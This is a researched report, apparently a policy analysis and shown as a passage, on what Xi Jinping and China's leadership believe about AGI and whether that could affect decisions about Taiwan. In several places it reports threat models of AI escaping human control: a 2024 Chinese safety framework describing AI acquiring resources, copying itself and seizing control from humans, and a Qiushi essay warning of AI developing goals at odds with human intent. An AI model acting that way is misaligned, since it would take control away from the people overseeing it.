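# What China's leaders are likely to believe about AGI, and whether it would change their policy on Taiwan

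## Why might AGI matter to China's decisions on Taiwan?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, which the People's Republic of China claims as its territory and reserves the right to take by force. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used to train and run AI, so a war there would disrupt AI development everywhere. A government might also weigh war and peace differently if it expected AGI to determine which country leads the world than if it expected a useful industrial technology. The decision to use force would rest mainly with Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party, and outsiders know little about what he expects from AI.

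### AGI and what might follow it

Researchers do not agree on where AGI begins. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes testing for it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a lower threshold, roughly the intelligence of the median human on cognitive tasks. Surveys of experts often ask instead when machines will do most jobs as well as a typical worker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore advises decision-makers to treat AGI as a family of concepts with different strategic implications. An official who says AGI is near or distant could mean any of these concepts.

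The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told *The Diplomat* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the term used interchangeably with "AGI". But 通用 also means "general-purpose", so a speaker may mean only a model that handles many kinds of work.

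Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which compares the AI with human beings in general. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the AI to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually all domains. An AI more capable than any single physicist but less capable than a national laboratory would not meet this definition.

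AGI may lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. The worry for rival states is that a lead of a few months could widen once this process begins, perhaps into a decisive advantage, large enough for one state to impose its will on the others. Nobody knows whether this would happen. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments, training runs and new hardware would still take time, energy and money even if machines did all the thinking, and that returns may diminish.

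In late 2026 AI is extremely strong at some of this work and patchy at the rest. Genewein and colleagues list cases in which AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American testing organisation METR, adds that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. On its original measure, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. The models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's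 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The same article mentions another METR study, from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the American company Anthropic. Because the record is so uneven, well-informed people can look at the same systems and disagree about how far off AGI is, and Chinese officials, who have the same evidence, could disagree too.

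### Who decides in Beijing

China is a one-party state in which the Party outranks the government at every level. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes a party of 100 million with a Central Committee of about 200 members at the top. About two dozen Central Committee members form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. Xi has been the Party's General Secretary and chairman of its Central Military Commission since 2012. Through the commission he commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which formally serves the Party and not the country. He is best known abroad as president, but that office carries limited responsibilities.

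Wang Huning, who ranks fourth in the Party, manages Taiwan policy. A small leading group on Taiwan affairs, which successive General Secretaries have headed since the 1990s, coordinates the military, the intelligence services and the Party's other arms. Beijing keeps the group's workings secret.

Yun Sun (2022), in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, described Xi's authority as General Secretary as paramount, but noted that foreign and security policy can require wider approval, from the Standing Committee, the Politburo or even the Central Committee. A war over Taiwan would be an obvious case. But this approval may not restrain Xi much. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) found that the Party had come to equate loyalty to itself with loyalty to Xi, which helps coordination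 but makes mistakes harder to correct.

China's military leadership has shrunk sharply. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the PLA's top general, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, counts more than 100 senior officers whom Xi has removed, or who have gone missing, since 2022. Zhang Shengmin is the only general left on the Central Military Commission with Xi. He joined the Politburo in October 2026 (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026), and his other post is in the office that polices officers' conduct. So what "China's leaders" believe is largely what Xi believes, which makes it important what the people around him dare to tell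 him.

Much of the evidence on what China's leaders believe about AGI comes from Politburo study sessions. The Politburo has held two on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, described in 2025 how study sessions work. The top leaders gather for about two hours, usually to hear an academic lecture on a subject the General Secretary has made a priority. Party staff choose the lecturer and help shape the talk, sometimes over three months and as many as three rehearsals. Xi then makes closing remarks, and the public gets an official summary of those remarks but no transcript of the discussion. Xi has generally made up his mind before the session, and he uses the summary to tell officials what he wants them to think. The summary is therefore good evidence of policy, but it leaves out any doubts he had and any questions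 he asked the lecturer.

### Taiwan's position

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. Japan ruled Taiwan as a colony from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island. The Communists won the mainland in 1949 and founded the People's Republic there. The defeated government retreated to Taiwan, where its ruling party, the Kuomintang, governed under martial law until 1987. Taiwan has elected its presidents directly since 1996, and power has changed hands peacefully three times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026).

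The People's Republic has never controlled Taiwan (Congressional Research Service 2026, brief on Taiwan's defence). Beijing nonetheless regards the island as part of China and calls its goal "reunification", though "unification" is the more neutral word. Xi has promised to strive for a peaceful outcome but says Beijing "will never promise to renounce the use of force". Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party, maintains that Taiwan is already a sovereign country. The opposition Kuomintang prefers engagement with Beijing and remains open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland.

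The United States deliberately leaves parts of its position on Taiwan undefined. In 1979 it moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. It "acknowledged" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, describes Washington as regarding the island's ultimate status as undetermined. The Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed the same year, directs the government to supply Taiwan with arms for self-defence and to maintain America's own capacity to resist the use of force against the island. The act does not specify whether the United States would use that capacity. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, leaves Beijing uncertain whether America would intervene.

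President Trump has made US policy on Taiwan harder for Beijing to predict. His administration announced an $11 billion arms package in December 2025, the largest ever for Taiwan. In May 2026 he put a further $14 billion package on hold and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He still had not signed it when he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi proposed cooperation on AI at that meeting and also warned of "great turbulence" over Taiwan. That he raised both subjects in one meeting is only weak evidence that he connects them.

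### From pressure to invasion

"Attacking Taiwan" covers several different acts, and Beijing already practises the mildest form of coercion, which stops short of war. Its ships and aircraft patrol around the island daily, the PLA holds large drills nearby, and Chinese officials court sympathetic groups in Taiwan and try to keep its government out of international bodies.

A quarantine would go a step further. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* defines it as an operation in which China's coast guard and other law-enforcement agencies, supported by the military, control traffic to the island. In one scenario, Beijing announces new customs rules, gives shipping companies 48 hours to comply, and then boards vessels that have not filed declarations with Chinese authorities. If most companies comply, China's ships begin to withdraw after about a week, and China has shown that it can set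 the rules for trade with Taiwan. The study considers a quarantine more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. Responding to one would also be awkward. Only 13 percent of the American specialists and 9 percent of the Taiwanese specialists CSIS surveyed were completely confident that the United States would intervene militarily. But CSIS doubts that a quarantine alone could make Taiwan surrender.

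In a blockade, the military would lead and would try to cut off most traffic to Taiwan. Taiwan is very vulnerable to this because it imports about 97 percent of its energy and 70 percent of its food, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, and reportedly holds less than two months' worth of coal and natural gas for its power stations. China could also seize one of Taiwan's small outlying islands. CSIS's *Report Launch*, a discussion of a blockade wargame, mentions this option alongside blockade and invasion. An invasion, which means landing troops on the main island and holding it, is the most dangerous option for Beijing, but the only one that would not depend on Taipei giving in.

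Beliefs about AGI would make some of these options more attractive than others. A leader who thought he had two years before a rival took a decisive lead in AGI would gain little from gradually restricting shipping. One who wanted Taiwan's chips to keep flowing would have reason to avoid both a blockade and an invasion.

### Chips

Those chips come mainly from TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to the designs of American firms such as Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States and allies including Japan and the Netherlands have also used export controls to limit China's purchases of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. The importance of these controls depends on how much AI progress owes to compute, the computing power available to train and run models. Genewein and colleagues break recent growth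 into three factors: each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold gain each year. The first two factors depend on a steady supply of new and better chips. American AI companies therefore rely heavily on factories in Taiwan, just across a strait from China, and Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips those factories make.

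### Three questions

Whether any of this affects Beijing's choices depends on three questions that are easy to run together.

China's leaders may think AGI is impossible, distant, or close. They may expect it soon but doubt that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. Or they may worry most about losing control of it, meaning that AI would act against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. Public statements are much better evidence about some of these beliefs than others, and Xi has reasons to keep quiet about the ones that would interest Washington most.

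The same forecast about AGI could support several policies on Taiwan, and would not be enough on its own to justify an attack. If Xi became convinced that AGI was a few years off, that it would decide the balance of power, and that the United States would build it first, he might consider going to war before China's position weakened, in the hope of cutting off America's supply of Taiwanese chips. He might equally decide that such a war would wreck China's own AI industry, or that bargaining over export controls was a better way to catch up. If he instead expected China to build AGI first, he could reasonably wait.

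Other considerations could outweigh beliefs about AGI. Beijing claimed Taiwan before the integrated circuit was invented. Xi also has to consider the state of a military whose high command he has just removed, the likely US response, the economy, Taiwanese politics and his own standing in the Party. If these factors already rule out an attack or make one likely, even a sincere and strongly held belief about AGI might not change his decision. Such a belief would matter most if the decision were otherwise close.

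## What have Xi Jinping and the Party said about advanced AI?

For most of the past decade, Xi and the Party described AI mainly as an industry that China had to master before its rivals did. They mentioned the risks from the start, but usually in a sentence near the end of a text. In 2026 they emphasized the risks more. Xi spoke in public about humans losing control of AI, and in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Specialists disagree about how much this change means, partly because some of the texts carry much more authority than others and partly because several important words are hard to translate.

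### From the 2017 plan to the Five-Year Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It aimed for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and promised to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), a phrase officials have repeated ever since. Ministries and provinces write their own targets and budgets to match a plan like this, so it is good evidence of where Beijing meant to spend money, but it reveals very little about AGI. It was finished about a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, and many of its goals were practical, such as smarter factories, hospitals and cities.

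Xi gave his own view at the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018. In the official summary, he called AI a "strategic handle" for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and compared it to the lead goose in a flock because progress in AI pulls other technologies along. He asked officials to study and prevent potential risks, and repeated the 2017 phrase about safety and control, but most of the summary is about competition and growth.

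The Politburo mentioned AGI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It told officials to attach importance to developing AGI, to build a good environment for innovation and to guard against risks. The instruction came from a regular meeting on the economy, where members make decisions, so it has more formal authority than anything from a study session. But it is only one sentence, and it follows one about the power grid and charging points for electric cars. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous, so the members may have meant only general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors.

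Chinese officials said more about the risks of AI over the next two years. In October 2023 Xi announced a set of principles for governing AI worldwide, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *全球人工智能治理倡议* ("Global AI Governance Initiative"). The Initiative states that how AI is governed affects the fate of all humanity, and that the technology brings risks that are hard to foresee. Sheehan (2024), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still bound up with geopolitical competition and the drive for better technology. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety that went further than any leader had. It listed the danger that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Official technical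 documents therefore raised the idea of losing control to AI well before Xi spoke about it.

At the second study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also risks "never encountered before". Zhang later quoted this line as the guide for policy in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"). Xi admitted that China was behind in places and told officials to face up to the gaps. He wanted the country to concentrate its efforts on high-end chips and basic software. He also called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed that this call closely resembled documents that a new Chinese AI safety association had handed out at a summit in Paris that year. One of the association's aims was to set warning thresholds for AI systems that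 might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The contributor concluded that the Party's top leaders were listening to safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. That may be right, but the evidence is a similarity between two texts, and the words "catastrophic" and "existential" are the association's, not Xi's.

In October 2025, the Party published its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The parts on AI are mostly about using it. The Party promised to carry out AI Plus, its policy of spreading AI through industry, science, services and government, and to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. Its list of future industries includes robots with AI, nuclear fusion, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces, but not AGI. This is consistent with leaders seeing AI chiefly as a way to raise productivity,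 but leaders who were racing for AGI would have little reason to announce it in a five-year plan.

In January 2026 Xi raised the subject of losing control at another Politburo study session. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, reports this in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of comments by specialists on Chinese technology policy. The session was about future technologies in general, and Arcesati does not count it as a statement specifically about AI. Such a statement came six months later.

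### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event he had never attended in person. Arcesati calls his speech there one of Xi's most significant public interventions on AI. His fullest earlier remarks came from closed study sessions, while this speech was addressed to both the country and foreign governments.

Xi began by asking how humans can get along with "thinking machines", according to *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (Ma, 2026). The Chinese phrase, 当机器开始思考, means "when machines begin to think". Chinese verbs have no tense, so Xi could have meant machines that already think or machines that might do so later. His other questions were about keeping people secure when algorithms take part in decisions, about ethics, and about sharing the benefits of AI while the gap between countries widens.

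The second of Xi's four pieces of advice was about risk. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he stressed that AI must always remain under human control. It is hard to establish what he meant by control because the usual word, 可控 ("controllable"), has several meanings. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. The April 2025 summary contains two of these meanings. Xi asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and for chips and software that are "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. The word for safety, 安全, also means security.

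The term 失控 ("loss of control") is more specific. Chinese speakers use it for a car that skids or a fire that spreads, and Arcesati thinks Xi was probably referring to AI systems that misbehave. She describes the speech as his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specifically of AI. Neither Xinhua's English summary of the speech nor its long Chinese commentary from the same day, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), uses the word. The commentary has the milder "safe and controllable". So the official press did not treat loss of control as the main point. Commentators also use 失控 somewhat loosely. Zhang lists technology going out of control last, after risks such as biased algorithms, misused data and leaks of personal information.

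Xi also distinguished between 内生 and 衍生 risks, which DigiChina translates as "inherent and secondary". Inherent risks arise inside the technology itself, such as from a flaw in how a model works. Secondary risks come from its use, such as job losses or fake videos made by criminals. Arcesati takes the distinction as a hint that Xi worries about models behaving unpredictably. But she doubts that China's leaders are concerned about alignment as researchers elsewhere understand it, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. An essay in *Qiushi* just before the speech led her to think that the Party has a broader idea of human control, in which people also keep their own judgement and their power over machines. She was probably referring to *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool of people"), a commentary published under the pen name Wen Ping (2026).

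Xinhua's commentary calls for using humanity's common values to shape the values of AI. This sounds very much like alignment, but the worry is more likely to be AI that spreads American culture than AI that disobeys its makers. The phrase is part of Xi's third piece of advice, on protecting the diversity of civilisations, and "humanity's common values" is a slogan the Party uses to compete with Western talk of universal values.

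Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, was struck that Xi gave safety a prominent place this time, because Chinese leaders had usually left it to the end of their remarks or mentioned it in a list. He had also spent longer on it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Chinese officials treated the safety of the most powerful models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models neared the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic, because a country that wants to lead on AI governance has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. She also singles out Xi's call for an early warning system, but he had already asked for one in April 2025. The prominence he gave safety and his explicit reference to loss of control were new.

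Xi's first piece of advice is in tension with his second. He encouraged open-source AI, which means releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, found his support notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies would keep releasing their models this way. Training the biggest models costs more each year, so the companies need revenue, and stronger models are more dangerous in the wrong hands. She thinks Xi still sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, though she expects stricter testing before release. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so Xi's support would be very hard to explain if he believed that Chinese models were about to escape human control. He may think that the danger is remote, or that open models are unlikely to cause it.

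At the end of the speech, Xi asked for help for poorer countries so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice". He also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Xi was addressing the many countries without leading AI companies, and that American officials who dismiss such lines forget they are not the audience. The phrase "new historical injustice" suggests that Xi expects exclusion from AI to do lasting harm, but he could expect that without believing in AGI, since being late to electricity or steam power did lasting harm too.

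### The argument over slowing down, and the American term

In September 2026, researchers at the American AI company Anthropic warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Beijing nevertheless refused to slow down. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering".

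On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI. His ministry is responsible for intelligence work and for protecting the Party's rule. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen described six main risks from AI, including one to the security of China's political regime. Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, rather than that AI will go rogue. A minister of state security is likely to emphasize political threats, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's views than of Xi's. But it shows that a senior official who writes about AI and "security" may be thinking of the Party's hold on power.

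After a state visit later that month, the American account of the two presidents' talks used "super intelligence" where it would normally have used "artificial intelligence". Reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the change. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson replies that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the choice of term, and adds that the advancement of AI is "an ongoing process". The Chinese version, in Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), uses the word 提法, which means a way of putting something. The ministry was being polite about American wording, and did not adopt the term or say that superintelligence exists or is near.

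Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term. The American government may therefore now use "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded in a Chinese policy journal, arguing that a new name would not solve AI's economic problems, above all that huge corporate spending had produced few efficiency gains outside the technology industry. Chinese policy journals evidently publish scepticism about AI as well as alarm.

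### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

The most dramatic sentence in the record is from Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. In it, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion"), AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect, and major risks "threatening human survival" might even appear. Qing Yuan also writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that traditional assessments cannot predict the limits of their abilities.

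Translators disagree about whether 智能爆发 means "intelligence explosion" or something weaker. The mathematician I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" in 1965 to mean recursive self-improvement that continues until machines far surpass human intelligence. But 爆发 is also the ordinary word for a volcanic eruption or the outbreak of an epidemic, and Chinese has another word, 爆炸, for the explosion of a bomb. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates the phrase as "intelligence explosion" but reports that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst", which could just mean a period of very fast progress.

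The surrounding text gives some support to the stronger translation. Qing Yuan has already described AI as able to improve itself autonomously, and the disputed sentence is about the danger that AI will acquire its own goals in the process. But the essay opens with Xi's remark that AI innovation has entered an unusually active period, and 爆发 could refer to that activity. The choice of translation affects whether *Qiushi* has endorsed the theory of runaway self-improvement, but in either translation Qing Yuan writes that AI might threaten human survival.

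Whether the essay announces a policy is a separate dispute. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?") repeated the sentence word for word on the journal's website on 27 November, so it was not a slip. Editors at the Party's own journal would be unlikely to publish such a claim twice if they thought Xi found it ridiculous.

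The case against is that the warning has almost no effect on the rest of the essay. Most of Qing Yuan's examples of danger are more familiar: forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. The essay's remedies largely repeat Xi's July speech, including the passages on inherent and secondary risks, human control and the overuse of national security. Qing Yuan asks governments to draw safety red lines but also to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and recommends starting international cooperation with non-sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing Yuan never proposes slowing down. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), published on the website the same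 day, reprints the remedies but leaves out the threat to human survival.

Someone who believed that AI might soon wipe out humanity would probably propose stronger measures than sharing weather forecasts. The essay also seems to have a diplomatic purpose, since it appeared just before Xi was due to meet Trump and blames "certain countries" for export controls and for damaging trust between the great powers. Most likely, the leadership now allows high-level discussion of the danger and finds it useful in arguing for international rules on China's terms, but has not made it the basis of policy.

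### How much weight each kind of text can bear

A speech that Xi gives in person has the most authority, because officials throughout the system have to study and act on it. Qing Yuan calls Xi's July remarks the fundamental guide for dealing with the challenges of AI governance, and bases the essay's proposals on them. But Xi's staff will have drafted the speech with foreign delegations in mind, so it is unlikely to reveal doubts, fears or military plans.

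Official summaries rank close behind. When the Politburo reports a decision, as it did in April 2023, it commits the whole leadership, but the report is often too brief to interpret with confidence. Study session summaries are longer and closer to Xi's own thinking. National plans rank about as high and are more useful for tracing funding, but many ministries shape the wording, so it tends to be acceptable to all of them.

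The authority of an essay in *Qiushi* depends on who signed it. The journal regularly opens with an article under Xi's name, often an old speech published more fully than before, and these articles carry his authority. Qing Yuan's essay lacks that authority, and its byline, which gives no post or institution, looks like a pen name. Essays of this sort show what the Party's editors consider correct and timely, but they may go a little beyond what leaders have said, so it would be a mistake to quote one as Xi's opinion.

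Newspaper dialogues carry still less authority, even in the Party's main daily. People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), from January, is a conversation between Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the paper's commentator Peng Fei. Peng complained that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng argued that the usual way of teaching human values to AI, in which people's reactions to its answers guide its training, would very likely fail with a superintelligence. He thought it safer for such an AI to develop its own moral intuition and empathy. He also said it was better to slow down slightly and make AI safe than to rush and lead humanity into ruin. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English a month later, with an editors' note that the views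 were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

That dialogue did not predict what the leadership would do. Eight months after Zeng used the Party's most important newspaper to recommend a slower pace, Beijing rejected American calls for one. The dialogue did show that a respected scientist could make such a recommendation in public.

Scholars' articles have the least official standing and the widest range. A Fudan University report calls the risk from superintelligence "existential", a word that Xi has not used in the official accounts of his speeches. In a Party journal, Tang (2026), *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions of the times on AI development"), took up Xi's question about thinking machines. Tang, who heads the School of International Studies at Peking University, wrote that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds but lacks intuition, and he left open whether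 it always will. He warned that relations between people and AI would be complicated and dangerous until people learned to treat one another humanely. In the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Wang (2026), *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？* ("When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?"), answered another of Xi's questions, about technology and ethics, by discussing students who let AI do their homework and forget how to think. Xi's questions were broad enough to allow both answers, so neither article reliably shows what he had in mind.

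Scholars still matter, because some of their ideas reach the leadership. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi's pronouncements, and that intellectuals help to inspire and frame it. Loss of control is a plausible example, since researchers and standards writers were discussing it in 2024 and Xi took it up in 2026. The same could happen with the "intelligence explosion", and the sign would be a speech or article under Xi's own name that mentions it.

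### What the record leaves out

Xi does not use the term AGI in the official accounts of his remarks in 2018, April 2025 and July 2026, nor does he say when he expects it to be built. He has said that AI matters to global competition, but not that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. He has not said publicly how he would weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of falling behind. His support for both open-source AI and human control suggests that he would prefer not to prioritize one risk over the other.

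Taiwan doesn't come up in these accounts either, or in Qing Yuan's essay. The recommendations for the Five-Year Plan cover AI and unification in separate chapters and don't connect them. These omissions are weak evidence that Xi sees no connection, because a leader who saw a link between AGI and an attack would be foolish to mention it in a published summary or at a conference full of foreign officials. In the *Forum*, Taiwan appears only in a remark by Costigan about Xi's promise to respect other cultures. To depend less on Chinese models, Taiwan is building its own language model, trained on government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and the traditional characters that the mainland no longer uses. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

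## Do China's leaders expect AGI soon, and do they think it will decide world power?

China's leaders clearly consider AI vital to national power, but until recently they did not act as though AGI were close. There is more reason now than at the start of 2026 to think they may expect it soon. Beijing has since written AGI into its Five-Year Plan and started to guard its best models, and the heads of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AI that builds better AI. Xi's published remarks don't settle whether the leadership expects AGI soon or thinks it will decide world power, so outsiders have to infer this from what the Party funds, what it restricts and whom its leaders meet.

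### Four separate beliefs

American commentators often ask whether Beijing is "AGI-pilled", which ChinaTalk defined in early 2025 as believing that AI able to surpass people in essentially every field will probably arrive within years, not decades. The question is too coarse for predicting policy, because a leader could hold any of four beliefs without the others: that AI is important, that AGI is near, that AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, and that AGI is dangerous.

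Electricity was very important, but no country came to dominate the world by having it first. A leader might expect AGI in three years but also expect China to copy it six months later, and so see coming second as a tolerable setback. Another might think AGI is decades away and still worry about how today's chatbots affect public opinion. Leaders who consider AI dangerous might mean that it threatens humanity or that it threatens the Party's hold on power, and the second threat could come long before the first. A leader who feared AGI would threaten the Party might want to slow its development, or to speed it up so that the Party controlled the first AGI.

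Many people in Washington hold several of these beliefs together. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) describes a "race to the bomb" logic among American officials, who feared that China would upend the balance of power if it reached AGI first. This fear later became a main reason for the export controls on chips. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin adds that Washington expects the winner's advantage to be permanent. Graylin doubts that the evidence supports a strategy built on that expectation. If Xi reasoned the same way as Washington, he would see an American lead in AGI as a threat to China's survival as a great power. Specialists disagree about whether he reasons this way.

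### The case that Beijing sees another general-purpose technology

Chan, who writes a newsletter on Chinese industrial policy, thinks Beijing treats AI as something like electricity or the internet, a powerful technology that improves many industries but does not mark a sharp break in history. He points out that the 2017 AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing, as a subject for mathematical research. AI Plus, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025, does not refer to AGI directly. It closely resembles Internet Plus, a 2015 policy to spread the internet through industry and public services. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that the contest was over who could make the most of it in the long run.

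The Politburo did use the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, but Chan and other sceptics cite a follow-up article in *People's Daily* that explained it as "general AI", in contrast to "specialised AI" built for a single task. Yet in Chan's own translation, the article equates general AI with "strong AI", which can draw inferences as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. That describes something more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023. According to ChinaTalk, the article also placed general AI in its "early stages", so its author most likely had something close to AGI in mind but thought it was a long way off.

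Chinese forecasts also tend to predict slower progress than American ones. Chan found official timelines for adopting AI but none for an explosive take-off in its abilities. In 2025, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI company, warned that AI might take over human work in 10 to 20 years.

Chinese technologists also seem confident of catching up. At a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent, argued that once someone shows that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it rapidly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, made the same point about the internet, which began in America but flourished in China. If China's leaders share this confidence, even an American AGI might not alarm them much. But if AGI sped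 up AI research, which electric cars could not do for their own development, the leader could keep moving further ahead of the teams copying it.

Other observers agree with Chan about Beijing's priorities. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race misleading and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as intent on wide domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. But governments can pursue both adoption and AGI, and a second group of analysts believes China is doing so.

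### The case that AGI is already a goal of the state

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes how local governments have pursued AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, build shared training data and explore "new paths toward AGI", including AI modelled on the brain and AI that learns through a body. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and held a national competition in which more than 300 teams took part and some could win subsidies worth millions. Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025, the same month as the Politburo's second study session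 on AI.

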